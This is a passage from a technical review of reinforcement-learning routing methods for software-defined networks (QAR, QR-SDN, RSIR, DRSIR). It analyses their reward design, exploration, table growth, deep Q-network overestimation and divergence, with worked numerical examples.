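The reward penalizes packet loss only weakly. At equal weights, losing one packet in a hundred lowers a link's score by 0.02, the same as having one percentage point less spare capacity, though the lost packets would probably hurt a video call far more. The reward also has no term for variation in delay, which Lin and colleagues list among the needs of real-time multimedia.

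### Rewards that pay for detours

A learner adds up rewards along the path, so the total depends on both the number of hops and their quality. In their main test, Lin and colleagues set θ₂ and φ₂ to 0.5 and all the other weights to 1. On an idle network with no losses and equal delays, the loss term and B₁ are both 1 and the other terms are 0, so each hop earns 2 − g. Lin and colleagues do not give the value of g.

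If g were 1, each hop would have a reward of +1. At a discount factor of 0.9, a three-hop path to the destination would have a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, while a packet that circled for 100 hops would have a return of almost 10, so the learner would do best by never delivering the packet. If g were 3, each hop would have a reward of −1, and the three-hop path would be better, with a return of −2.71 against almost −10 for circling. QAR settled on paths in the tests, which suggests that g was large enough there, but an operator who raised the bandwidth weight for video without raising g could make circling the better choice for the learner.

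Wumian and colleagues extended QAR into RLSR-Routing, which fixes this problem by subtracting from every reward a constant slightly larger than the sum of the weights, so no hop can earn more than −0.1. They also noted that QAR does not guarantee loop-free paths while it learns. Their controller chooses the whole path before it sends a test packet, never picks a switch twice, and writes the path into the packet's header. For a path of n hops, this cuts the messages between controller and switches from 2n to n + 1.

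Negative rewards cause a different problem. In Wumian and colleagues' example, the only route from a source to its destination takes four hops with a reward of −2 each, and the source also has a link to a dead end, where a failed trip earns −3. The learner would choose the dead end because −3 is higher than the real route's total of −8. They fix this by adding the penalty again at every failure, so the dead end's entry falls to −6, −9 and so on, and no longer estimates any real total reward. Lost packets count as failures too, so a hop that dropped several packets during a brief fault keeps a very low entry until the learner tries it again.

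Tao and colleagues had used a more targeted penalty, which applies only when a packet's path contains a cycle. It leaves the best policy unchanged, because that policy never sends packets in circles. Other designs penalize every hop. *An Overlay Multicast Routing Method Based on Network Situational Awareness* (2026) uses a small penalty per step to keep the learner from stalling. Rewarding only arrival can produce needlessly long paths, according to *Resilient Packet Forwarding* (2025).

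The reward terms remain hard to balance, whether manually or automatically. In *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026), language models wrote the reward functions. One function added a penalty per hop that the experts' version lacked. Another raised throughput during training, but its paths were longer and its performance was less stable after training.

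### The test on the Sprint network

Lin and colleagues simulated QAR on the North American backbone of the telecom company Sprint, with 25 switches and 53 links. They first varied the learning rate and the discount factor and recorded the number of hops in the path. Each episode, or attempt to find the destination, had at most 100 search steps. QAR converged only with a discount factor between 0.7 and 0.99. Within that range, the path fluctuated little when the learning rate was 0.5 or more.

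They took the result to mean that recent actions matter more than future ones, but the need for a high discount factor suggests the opposite. If every hop has a reward of −1, the totals for a five-hop and a six-hop path differ by γ⁵, which is 0.59 at γ = 0.9 and only 0.03 at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.5, a softmax learner would choose the two paths almost equally often unless its temperature is very low.

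They then varied the limit on search steps, with and without the QoS terms. Without them, the reward is just −g per hop, so the best path is the one with the fewest hops, which an ordinary shortest-path algorithm finds without any learning. QAR converged faster the higher the limit was. With the QoS terms, the limit mattered much more:

| Search steps allowed per episode | Effect of adding the QoS terms |
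|---|---|
| 10 | QAR no longer converged |
| 50 | QAR needed twice as many episodes |
| 100 | QAR needed about the same number of episodes |

A higher limit also makes each episode take longer to compute, which Lin and colleagues acknowledged adds to end-to-end delay. This delay recurs with every new flow because QAR resets its table to zero each time, as Wumian and colleagues pointed out. RLSR-Routing keeps a second table of general network conditions and can start each new search from it, which sped up convergence over a series of flows. But that table mixes experience from searches for different destinations, and a hop that is good for reaching one destination may be bad for another.

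QAR converged about as fast as conventional Q-learning without the QoS terms and faster with them. The claim that QAR outperforms Q-learning is based on this comparison of learning speed. Lin and colleagues did not report the delay, loss or throughput of the resulting paths. They also did not state whether the Q-learner used the same softmax rule and falling temperature, so a difference in exploration could explain the gap just as well as QAR's use of SARSA does.

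The parameter ranges come from one network, but Wumian and colleagues applied them to a different network of 16 nodes, setting both the learning rate and the discount factor to 0.9. The right temperature is at least as hard to transfer to another network. Sossalla tried four values between 0.00001 and 0.0008 with a modified softmax rule and found 0.00005 the most promising for latency and learning time. In QAR, changing the reward weights changes the size of the Q-values, so an operator who weights video and file transfers differently might also need a different temperature for each.

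Lin and colleagues listed fast adaptation and congestion avoidance among QAR's strengths, but they reported no test in which a link failed or demand changed, and no comparison with shortest-path routing under load. They also did not test how traffic would respond to QAR's own choices. Suppose one path has 6 megabits per second free and another has 5, and three video flows of 4 megabits per second start before the next measurement. QAR could send all three down the first path, which would then need 12 megabits per second. Its rules stay in place once installed, so traffic would not swing back and forth as it did on the ARPANET, but the three videos would stay on the crowded path while the free capacity on the other went unused. RLSR-Routing's reward counts the load that a new flow would add to each link, which would help if the controller placed the three flows one after another and updated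 the loads each time.

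## QR-SDN: one table for every combination of paths

QAR chose a path for each new flow and then left the flow there. Rischke, Sossalla and colleagues (2020), in *QR-SDN*, built a controller that also moves flows while they run and judges each arrangement by the latency of all the flows together. It keeps the packets of one flow on one path, so they normally arrive in order, but two flows between the same pair of switches can take different paths. Sossalla's 2019 thesis, which compared SARSA with Q-learning, describes an earlier version of this controller in detail.

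### Four switches and three flows

In the main example, traffic enters at switch 1 and leaves at switch 4. The fast path, through switch 2, has a latency of 20 milliseconds and carries up to 3 megabits per second. The wide path, through switch 3, has a latency of 28 milliseconds and carries up to 4 megabits per second. Three flows cross the network: A sends 3 megabits per second, and B and C send 2 each.

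Shortest-path routing puts all three flows on the fast path, which loses 4 of the 7 megabits per second. The packets that get through take about 130 milliseconds because they wait in a full queue. The best arrangement puts A on the fast path and B and C on the wide path. All the traffic then fits, and the average latency is 25.3 milliseconds.

The learner does not know these rates and capacities. Its state is the current path of every flow, so three flows with two paths each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. An action moves one flow to another path or leaves everything in place. (In a second version, one action can move all the flows at once.) The controller carries out the action, waits two seconds for the queues to settle and measures the latency d of each of the n flows. The reward is the negative of their root mean square:

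$$r = -\sqrt{\frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2}{n}}$$

Squaring the latencies gives extra weight to a single very slow flow. Three flows with latencies of 40 milliseconds each give a reward of −40. Latencies of 20, 20 and 80 milliseconds have the same average but give about −49.

The table below covers all eight states. Its latencies are estimates for the queue in Sossalla's tests, which held 30 packets. When full, that queue added about 116 milliseconds at 3 megabits per second, and it would add about 87 milliseconds at 4 megabits per second.

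| On the fast path | On the wide path | Traffic lost (Mbit/s) | Average latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 0 | 25 |
| B (or C) | A and C (or A and B) | 1 | 83 |
| B, C | A | 1 | 100 |
| A and B (or A and C) | C (or B) | 2 | 100 |
| none | A, B, C | 3 | 115 |
| A, B, C | none | 4 | 136 |

A learner that moves one flow at a time sometimes has to pass through a worse state to reach the best one. If only B is on the fast path, the learner can reach the best arrangement by moving A there and then moving B away, but the first move raises the average latency from 83 to 100 milliseconds. Q-learning can find this sequence because a Q-value includes later rewards. With the discount factor of 0.8 in Sossalla's tests, staying put is worth about −473, and moving A and then B is worth about −215.

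### Changing the rules in order

To move B from the fast path to the wide path, the controller adds a rule for B at switch 3, then changes the rule at switch 1 so that B's packets go to switch 3, and then deletes B's old rule at switch 2. If it changed switch 1 first, packets would reach switch 3 before it had a rule for them, and switch 3 would drop them or send them to the controller. On longer paths, the controller in Sossalla's procedure adds the rules on all the new switches, then changes the existing rules one by one, starting nearest the destination, and then deletes the rules no longer needed.

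The procedure deletes the old rules without pausing first, so some packets could still be lost. If B's old path was congested, up to 116 milliseconds' worth of traffic may be waiting on the way to switch 2 and could arrive after the rule there is deleted. A short wait before the deletions would fix this. Packets can also arrive out of order. When B moves from the wide path to the fast one, a new packet can overtake packets sent up to 8 milliseconds before it, or much earlier if the wide path has a queue. TCP may treat this as loss and slow down, but Sossalla tested only flows that used UDP, which sends at whatever rate the application sets.

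### Latency probes

OpenFlow counters record packets and bytes, not delay, so the controller measures latency with probes. Once a second it sends each switch a 64-byte packet containing the switch's identifier and the time, and tells the switch to send it out of every port. The neighbouring switch has no rule for this type of packet and passes it back to the controller. If a probe returns after 13 milliseconds, and the round trips between the controller and the two switches take 2 and 4 milliseconds, the controller subtracts half of each round trip to get a link latency of 13 − 1 − 2 = 10 milliseconds. This assumes that the connections to the controller are uncongested and equally fast in both directions.

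Probes wait in the same queues as the data, so their travel times include any delay from congestion. But a full queue also drops probes. When 7 megabits per second arrive at a link that carries 3, the queue drops about 57% of packets. At that rate, it would drop both probes of a two-second step about a third of the time.

In Sossalla's version, the controller then waits until it has a measurement for every link, and the flows stay on their current paths in the meantime, so the most congested arrangements last longest. A link that failed completely would return no probes, and the thesis describes no limit on the wait, so the learner could stop making decisions just when it needed to move flows off the dead link.

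The probes can also add to the delay they measure. In one of Sossalla's tests, shortest-path routing overloaded the link from switch 1 to switch 2. Traffic then left switch 2 at exactly the capacity of the next link, and the few extra probes were enough to fill that link's queue as well.

### Exploration and starting values

Epsilon-greedy exploration did not converge within tens of hours at any fixed setting that Rischke and colleagues tried. The example shows why. With ε = 0.1, a learner in the best state takes a random action in one step out of ten, and three of its four actions move a flow, so it leaves the best state about every 27 seconds. Moving B or C to the fast path loses 2 megabits per second, and moving A to the wide path loses 3, in each case until at least the next step.

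Upper-confidence-bound exploration (UCB) replaces these random moves with a bonus for actions that the learner has rarely tried. It picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s,a) is the number of times the learner took that action there, and c sets the size of the bonus. An action with no tries goes first.

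For example, the learner may have stayed in place 90 times in some state, with a Q-value of −140, and moved flow B 10 times, with a Q-value of −150. With c = 30, the scores are −133.2 for staying and −129.6 for moving B, so the learner moves B. If the Q-values stay the same, the bonus for moving B shrinks enough after five more tries that the learner goes back to staying. That bonus then grows slowly because the logarithm keeps rising, so the learner tries moving B again at longer and longer intervals.

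Sossalla tried values of c from 10 to 100 and found that 30 worked best overall. A modified softmax rule did slightly better. The usual softmax formula did not work with the starting values he first chose, so he made the probability of an action proportional to exp(−1/(τQ)), which works for negative Q-values.

This rule explores much more when latencies are high. With τ = 0.00005, an action with a Q-value of −140 is over 10,000 times as likely as one with −150, but an action with −600 is less than twice as likely as one with −610. The learner therefore stays with a good arrangement and moves flows almost at random when all its options look bad. This helps it escape from congestion, but most of the exploration happens when the network is busiest and bad moves do the most harm.

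Every reward is negative, so starting the table at zero makes the learner favour untried actions, as in van der Hooft and colleagues' video player. The initial zeros also distort the updates, because the target contains a zero instead of a realistic estimate until the learner has tried every action in the next state. Sossalla first started the table at minus infinity to avoid this, but found no τ at which softmax tried new actions often enough and still distinguished well between the others.

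He settled on −140, the total discounted reward if latency stays at 28 milliseconds forever (−28 ÷ (1 − 0.8)). This suits the four-switch network. Staying in any congested arrangement is worth far less than −140, so the learner keeps trying new moves until it finds the best arrangement. Staying there is worth about −128, which is better than an untried action, so the learner mostly stops trying new ones.

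The same starting value could fail on another network. If a mediocre arrangement had a latency of 25 milliseconds and the best one 10, staying in the mediocre one would be worth −125, and the learner would probably settle there without trying the moves that lead to the best one. If even the best arrangement had a latency of 60 milliseconds, staying in it would be worth −300, and the learner would keep leaving it until it had tried nearly everything else. Sossalla counted it as an advantage that the system needs no latency information in advance, but an operator would need some to choose the starting value.

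*Improved Exploration Strategy for Q-Learning Based Multipath Routing in SDN Networks* (Hassen, Meherzi and Ben Jemaa, 2024) later added congestion avoidance to the exploration phase of the same kind of controller, which reduced average latency, convergence time and computing time. It combined this with a rule that usually takes the action with the highest value and otherwise draws one by softmax, so exploration also favours higher-valued actions. With well-chosen settings, the combination beat epsilon-greedy, softmax and epsilon-greedy with an ε that shrinks over time.

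### Results at different loads

Over 20 runs in emulation, Rischke and colleagues' learner settled near step 90, after about three minutes. They also scaled the traffic of all three flows up and down. Up to 40% of full load, the learner had slightly higher latency than shortest-path routing. At those loads the flows total at most 2.8 megabits per second, which fits on the fast path, so the shortest path is best for all of them and exploration can only add delay. Above 43%, the fast path overflows, and the learner had lower latency than shortest-path routing.

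A program that knew the rates and capacities could check all eight arrangements almost instantly. The learner finds the answer from latency alone, so it could help when the capacities are unknown, as on a wireless link or a line rented from another operator.

Sossalla defined convergence as the earliest step after which the smoothed latency stayed within 5% of its final value. A run that gets stuck in a poor arrangement also converges by this definition, so the number of steps to convergence means little without the final latency.

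### Lost packets do not lower the reward

The controller calculates latency from the probes that return and ignores the ones that a queue drops. Once a queue is full, it adds the same delay however much traffic it drops, so the reward no longer reflects how overloaded the link is. In the table above, putting B and C on the fast path loses 1 megabit per second, and putting A and B there loses 2. Both have an average latency of 100 milliseconds and the same reward.

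This does no harm as long as some arrangement avoids congestion, because that arrangement also has the lowest latency. It matters once the network is overloaded. If all three flows grow by 10%, to 3.3, 2.2 and 2.2 megabits per second, every arrangement loses packets. Keeping A on the fast path and B and C on the wide path loses only 0.7 of the 7.7 megabits per second, but both queues are full and the average latency is about 122 milliseconds. Putting B alone on the fast path loses 1.5 megabits per second, but B's latency is then only 20 milliseconds, which brings the average down to 83 milliseconds. The learner would therefore choose this arrangement, even though A and C, which could be videos, would lose over a quarter of their packets.

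Sossalla observed this tendency above full load, where his learner kept as many flows as possible free of congestion. He noted that this favours small flows and puts the rest together on one link, where the drop rate rises sharply. The quadratic mean was supposed to make the outcome fairer, but it only accounts for differences in latency. A controller could include loss by comparing the packet counters at the two ends of each path, or by counting a missing probe as a very high latency.

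With TCP traffic, the reward could also fail to reflect a shortage of capacity. TCP senders slow down when they lose packets, so three flows could share the fast path at a fraction of the rates they need. Adaptive video players would probably switch to a lower bitrate, but the reward would include only the path's latency.

Sossalla's overload test also showed that the two-second wait could be too short. His flows were slightly smaller, at 2.75, 1.75 and 1.75 megabits per second, because a full queue on an exactly full link never empties. At these rates, a full queue on the fast path empties in about 1.4 seconds once A has the path to itself. At 110% load, B and C together use 3.85 of the wide path's 4 megabits per second, and a full queue there takes about 2.4 seconds to empty. The learner measured latency before that queue had emptied, so it recorded a high value for an arrangement in which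 B and C would soon have had no queueing delay, and it settled on an arrangement with two congested flows.

This breaks the Markov property, because the reward depends on the learner's earlier actions as well as on the current paths. Waiting longer would help, but it would slow learning proportionally and leave users on bad paths for longer.

### Changing load and joining flows

The amount of traffic is not part of the state either. The state "all flows on the fast path" has the same row in the table at 40% load, when it is the best arrangement, and at full load, when it is the worst. The learner therefore cannot store separate answers for different loads, and has to overwrite what it learned whenever demand changes.

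Sossalla tested this by running his network at 40% load for 200 steps and then raising the load to 100%. Latency under shortest-path routing rose sharply and stayed high. The learner's latency also rose, but the learner found an uncongested arrangement within about 40 steps, or 80 seconds. His learning rate of 0.8 made this possible. The value of staying on the fast path is about −100 at 40% load, and a single reward of −136 lowers it to about −193.

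He did not test what happens when load falls. The learner might stay on its detours, as Q-routing did. That would add little delay here, because at 40% load the arrangement for full load is only about 5 milliseconds slower than the best one. The added delay could be larger in a network with longer detours.

If the state also included one of three load levels for each flow, the learner could keep separate values for busy and quiet periods, but the example would have 216 states instead of 8.

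When a new flow arrives, the old table has no rows for it. Sossalla compared starting from scratch with merging, which copies each new row's values from the most similar old row and gives the starting value only to the new flow's moves. He also compared putting the new flow first on a random path with putting it first on the shortest one. In the original network, neither merging nor starting on the shortest path made much difference. When he swapped the capacities of the two paths, so that the faster path also had the higher capacity, merging helped but starting on the shortest path still did not.

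A likely reason is that merged values are useful only if the existing flows should stay on their current paths when a new flow joins. In the original network, B and C do not fit together on the fast path, so the best arrangement without A puts one of them on each path. When A joins, B and C should both be on the wide path, so the merged table favours the wrong arrangement. In the swapped network, B and C fit together on the fast path and should stay there when A joins.

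### How fast the table grows

The number of states is the number of paths per flow raised to the power of the number of flows. Even a tiny network with five paths per flow and ten flows has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 states.

The number of actions depends on the version. A learner that moves one flow at a time can switch any of the ten flows to one of four other paths, or change nothing, which makes 41 actions and about 400 million table entries. At two seconds per step, trying each entry once would take 25 years. For the version that can move all flows at once, the formula printed in *QR-SDN* seems to contradict the paper's own definition. A learner that can go from any arrangement to any other, or stay, has as many actions as states, and Sossalla's thesis counts them this way. The table for ten flows would then have about 95 trillion entries. The version that moves one flow at a time settled faster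 even in the four-switch network, where its table has 32 entries and the other version's has 64.

Sossalla measured the effect of size on networks with equal numbers of paths and flows, in which only one arrangement avoided congestion.

| Paths and flows | Table entries | Median steps to settle | Time at two seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 12 seconds |
| 3 | 189 | 468.5 | 16 minutes |
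| 4 | 3,328 | 3,396 | 1.9 hours |

With four paths and four flows, latency was also clearly above the best possible after the learner settled. Sossalla attributed this to too little exploration, but more exploration would have taken even longer. If five paths and five flows needed about one step per table entry, the learner would take a day and a half, and most flows would have ended long before that. Each time a flow arrives or departs, the set of states also changes, so on a busy network the learner might never try every entry in its table.

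The designers suggested three ways to make the table smaller. Rischke and colleagues proposed limiting direct routing to flows with high rates. Sossalla suggested treating all flows with the same entry and exit switches as one, or allowing each flow only a few paths. Either of these last two changes could rule out the best arrangement. In the four-switch example, A, B and C all enter at switch 1 and leave at switch 4, so treating them as one flow would put all 7 megabits per second on a single path.

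RLSR-Routing, Wumian and colleagues' extension of QAR, searches for one flow's path at a time, so its table does not need a row for every combination of paths. But placing flows one by one can leave no path with enough room for a later flow. If B arrives first and takes the fast path, and A then takes the wide one, C overloads whichever path it joins. QR-SDN can move A and B to make room for C, and it needs the large table to do so.

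Researchers now most often get around the table's size by replacing it with a neural network. Goteti and Reddy reviewed this work in *AI-driven routing pipeline in software-defined networks using DQL* (2025). They found that the neural networks typically raised throughput by 15 to 22% compared with a standard method that splits flows evenly over equally short paths, but took longer to train and made decisions more slowly.

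## DRSIR: a neural network in place of the table

QR-SDN's table grows too fast because it has a row for every combination of paths. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes a state as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. The controller stores only the weights, the numbers that determine how the neural network turns input into output, and there can be far fewer weights than table entries. But all states share the same weights, so correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

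### How a deep Q-network learns

Mnih and colleagues developed the method to play Atari video games, and routing researchers adopted it almost unchanged. As Ali, Erman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Hierarchical Deep Double Q-Routing*, it adds a replay memory and a second neural network to Q-learning. The learner repeats these steps:

1. It picks an action a in the current state s, usually the one with the best estimate and sometimes a random one.
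2. It stores the experience (state, action, reward r, next state s′) in the replay memory.
3. It draws a small random batch of experiences from the memory.
4. For each of them, it computes a target with the second neural network, called the target network, and compares it with the estimate of the main one, called the online network.
5. It changes the online network's weights slightly to bring the estimates closer to the targets.
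6. Every few hundred steps or so, it copies the online network's weights into the target network.

The gap in step 4 is the loss:

$$L(\theta) = \bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\bigr)^2$$

Here θ is the online network's weights and θ⁻ is the older copy. In the earlier example of a Q-learning update, with an estimate of −40 and a target of −47, the loss is 7² = 49. A table learner would move that one entry towards −47, whereas the neural network adjusts all its weights a little, in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

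The replay memory helps because successive measurements from a network resemble each other, and training on them in order slows learning. Random draws mix old and new experiences, and the learner can use each experience several times. But old experiences can be out of date. A controller that stored 10,000 experiences, one every two seconds, would hold five and a half hours of history, so after a link failure it would train mostly on experiences from before the failure.

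The target network keeps the targets fixed for a while. Without it, the same weights would produce both the estimate and its target, so each correction to the estimate would also move the target.

### RSIR, the version with a table

Before DRSIR, Casas-Velasco, Caicedo Rendon and da Fonseca (2020) used a table in *Intelligent Routing Based on Reinforcement Learning for Software-Defined Networking*. Their method, RSIR, chooses next hops as QAR does and starts a new table of zeros for each pair of source and destination. The cost of a link is the sum of its delay, its loss and the inverse of its free bandwidth, each rescaled so that none dominates. RSIR looks for the path with the lowest total cost, so its update takes a minimum, as in Q-routing.

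The controller measures the links every 10 seconds, and the learner searches on the stored measurements, so exploration uses only computing time. But this also makes learning unnecessary, because every link has a known, fixed cost during the search. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding lowest-cost paths, gives the exact answer, and Q-learning can at best match that answer. On a network of 23 switches, RSIR took 7.5 seconds to compute all the routes, while Dijkstra's algorithm took 5.

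RSIR still had lower average delay than Dijkstra's algorithm with only delay (by 35%), only loss (50%) or only free bandwidth (8%) as the link cost. A fourth version of Dijkstra's algorithm, which used the sum of all three, had under 3% lower delay than RSIR, but RSIR lost 10% fewer packets on average. The fourth version adds the raw measurements, so their units determine which matters most, while RSIR rescales them first. The test may therefore have compared two cost formulas more than it compared learning routes with computing them.

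### What DRSIR learns

*DRSIR* (Casas-Velasco, Caicedo Rendon and da Fonseca, 2021) replaces the table with a neural network. The learner now chooses a whole path instead of a hop. For each pair of source and destination switches, the controller lists the 20 shortest paths, and the learner picks one for all traffic between the two switches.

The state is only the pair. A network of 23 switches has 23 × 22 = 506 pairs, so it has 506 states and 10,120 combinations of pair and path. The measurements go into the reward, which is again a cost to minimise:

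$$R = \beta_1\,\frac{1}{b} + \beta_2\,d + \beta_3\,l$$

Here b is the free bandwidth on the path's tightest link, d is the sum of the link delays, and l is the fraction of packets lost along the path. Two links that each lose 1% give a path loss of 1.99%. The weights β were all 1 in the tests. The controller rescales each quantity relative to the lowest and highest values it has measured, so the worst path gets the same loss score whether it loses 0.01% of its packets or 10%.

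The controller measures, learns and installs paths in every 10-second interval. As in RSIR, the learner works on stored measurements, and each run of the published algorithm starts with fresh weights. In the tuning runs, the cost stopped falling after about 60 episodes of 30 steps. In those roughly 1,800 steps, the learner could have tried at most a fifth of the combinations of pair and path.

The controller could, without learning, compute the cost of all 10,120 combinations of pair and path from its measurements and pick the lowest-cost path for each pair. Q-learning is useful when an action affects what happens later. In DRSIR the learner moves on to another pair after each choice, and nothing in the published algorithm makes that pair depend on the chosen path. Future costs are then the same for all 20 paths, so the best path is the one with the lowest immediate cost. The tuning results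 fit this reading, since discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 gave nearly the same cost. Casas-Velasco and colleagues chose 0.1.

The neural network is also very small for the job. It has one input, a number that encodes the pair, followed by 50 hidden neurons and 20 outputs, so it has 1,120 weights in place of 10,120 table entries. With a single input and the type of neuron that DRSIR uses, the graph of each output against the input is a chain of at most 51 straight lines. On average, about ten pairs with neighbouring numbers share a line, although they may need quite different paths. On a network of 48 switches, 44 pairs share one. Because the numbering is arbitrary, it provides no basis for treating these pairs alike, as an input that described the links would.

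### Results on two emulated networks

The 23-switch network copies GÉANT, the European research and education network, with the capacities of its 37 links scaled down to between 1.55 and 100 megabits per second. Its traffic came from sixteen published measurements of the traffic between each pair of nodes. The second network was synthetic, with 48 switches, 60 links of 100 megabits per second and generated traffic. Both ran in the emulator Mininet and carried UDP traffic in strong bursts. For a fairer comparison, Casas-Velasco and colleagues changed RSIR so that it also chose among whole paths.

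| DRSIR compared with | Average delay, 23 switches | Average delay, 48 switches | Path length, 23 switches | Path length, 48 switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSIR, choosing whole paths | 14% lower | 24% lower | up to 8% shorter | 9% shorter |
| Dijkstra, delay only | 43% lower | 57% lower | 5% shorter | 23% shorter |
| Dijkstra, loss only | 59% lower | 36% lower | 10% shorter | 7% shorter |
| Dijkstra, free bandwidth only | 25% lower | 33% lower | 6% longer | under 1% longer |
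| Dijkstra, all three | 15% lower | 54% lower | 5% shorter | 17% shorter |

On the GÉANT network, DRSIR lost 51% fewer packets on average than the Dijkstra versions and 17% fewer than RSIR. On the larger network the reductions were 36% and 10%. Losses were small, below 0.1% on GÉANT for every method.

The comparison leaves out plain shortest-path routing with fixed costs, which served only as a reference for path length. All four Dijkstra versions chose routes from the latest measurements, as the first ARPANET metric did, so some of their delay may have come from traffic shifting back and forth between paths. DRSIR also reacts to 10-second measurements and could cause the same shifting, but the published results are hourly averages, which would hide it.

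It is also unclear why DRSIR did better than RSIR, since the two had the same paths and the same costs to minimise. If both had found the lowest-cost path for every pair, they would have routed identically, so at least one of them must sometimes have chosen another path. Perhaps the neural network's errors spread the pairs over more paths and kept them from crowding onto the lowest-cost links, much as out-of-date estimates kept Q-routing stable under load. Testing a controller that always picked the lowest-cost of the 20 paths would show whether this is right, but Casas-Velasco and colleagues did not do so.

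The neural network took 5.3 seconds to learn all the routes on the 23-switch network and 7.2 seconds on the larger one, compared with 2.8 and 4.7 for RSIR's table. Including the time to detect a change and install new rules, DRSIR needs 7.9 seconds to route around a failed link on the smaller network and 9.8 on the larger. Casas-Velasco and colleagues estimated that OSPF, a standard shortest-path routing protocol, takes about 9 seconds at its fastest settings. They did not measure how many packets were lost during rerouting.

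### Overestimated values

Q-learning tends to overestimate values because its target takes the highest of several noisy estimates. Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. At least one estimate is +1 three times out of four, so the expected maximum is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, even though each estimate is right on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt and colleagues, 2015) showed that estimation errors from any source, including a neural network, can cause this overestimation. In a method that minimises costs, such as DRSIR, the same bias makes the lowest estimate too low.

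The error then passes from state to state through the targets. If every state had the same two noisy actions, the bias b would settle at the solution of b = γ(b + 0.5), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, b is 4.5, nine times the error of a single maximum. With DRSIR's γ of 0.1, b is only about 0.06.

Because the bias grows with the number of choices, it can change which path looks best. With the same ±1 errors, a switch with two onward links looks 0.5 too good, and one with ten looks almost 1 too good. A learner that builds its path hop by hop would therefore favour well-connected switches, which may already be the busiest.

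Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value. In the example, whichever action the first set picks, the second set's error for it is as likely to be −1 as +1, so the expected value is 0, as it should be. Double DQN adapts this to deep Q-networks by using the two neural networks they already have. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives its target as

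$$r + \gamma\, Q\bigl(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\,\theta^-\bigr)$$

In Double DQN, the online network picks the next action and the target network values it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes this as only a partial remedy for overestimation. The likely reason is that the target network is an older copy of the online network, so both may overestimate the same action. DRSIR uses the target without this correction. Ali and colleagues use Double DQN in a scheme where nodes form groups and the leader of each group chooses the links between them.

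### When the estimates diverge

Estimates can also grow without limit. This can happen when three conditions hold together, a combination that Sutton and Barto, in their textbook on reinforcement learning, call the deadly triad:

- function approximation, which means that states share weights instead of having their own table entries;
- bootstrapping, which means that the target contains another estimate;
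- off-policy learning, which means that the learner trains on experience that its current policy would not produce in the same proportions.

A deep Q-network meets all three, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The last one comes from the replay memory and from exploration.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (Van Hasselt et al., 2018) illustrates the problem with an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997). The example has two states, and the learner estimates their values as w and 2w, where w is a single weight. State 1 leads to state 2 and all rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. Suppose w starts at 10, the discount factor is 0.9 and the learner updates only state 1. The target is 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is above the estimate of 10, so the learner raises w. This also raises the estimate for state 2, which raises the next target. At a learning rate of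 0.1, w grows by 8% per update and passes 20,000 within 100 updates. With these updates, w grows without limit at any discount factor above 0.5. If the learner updated state 2 as often as the process visits it, w would shrink to 0.

A target network only slows this growth, because the copied weight is larger each time. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) presents algorithms that use a target network and converge, but only for linear approximations, which are much simpler than neural networks. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019), Achiam, Knight and Abbeel analysed when an update brings the estimates closer to the correct values, and used the result to train stable learners for simulated robots without a target network.

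Van Hasselt and colleagues trained deep Q-networks on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings to find out how often the networks diverge in practice. Correct values could not exceed 100, but without a target network or a correction for overestimation, the estimates passed 100 in 61% of runs. Many rose above a million and then came back down, and none grew without bound. Target networks and Double DQN reduced the problem most. It was more common with larger neural networks and with replay that strongly favoured experiences with large errors.

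Casas-Velasco and colleagues report no divergence in DRSIR, and at a discount factor of 0.1 there was little risk of it. They plotted the reward during training but not the Q-values, so they could have missed a temporary rise in them. The closest result to divergence in the routing literature is in *Topology-Aware, Performance-Driven Adaptive Routing in Software-Defined Networks* (Goteti and Reddy, 2025), where Q-values fluctuated when the learning rate was above 0.15. That method used a table, which does not share weights between states, so noisy rewards probably caused the fluctuations.

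One way to avoid the problem is to train only on experience from the current policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this guarantees convergence for linear approximations when the learner estimates the value of a fixed policy. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks, and *Learning to Play* (2026) mentions an example in which such training diverged.

### Routing with deep learning since DRSIR

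Later designers gave the neural network more information. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Adaptive Traffic Routing in Next-gen Networks* (2024) kept deep Q-learning but used a graph neural network, which takes the topology and the properties of links and nodes as input. Its method raised throughput by up to 7.8% and cut delay by up to 16.1% compared with OSPF.

Krishnan, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Opportunistic Routing in Software-Defined LEO–Terrestrial Systems*, combined a deep Q-network with a fixed rule called backpressure, which sends packets from longer queues to shorter ones and favours faster links. A controller on a geostationary satellite decides which low-orbit satellites pass packets to each other, to get them to any satellite in contact with a ground station. The researchers added a preference for satellites with a good connection to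 the ground, and trained a Double DQN to correct the rule's decisions. The reward is positive when queues are shorter than backpressure alone would have left them.

In simulations with real orbital data, the average queue was 1.6% shorter than under backpressure when each satellite had one neighbour, and 12.1% shorter with five. It was also 3.9 to 18.1% shorter than with a Double DQN without an underlying rule. These figures imply that the Double DQN alone did worse than backpressure when each satellite had one neighbour. The simulations left out the delay between the controller and the satellites.

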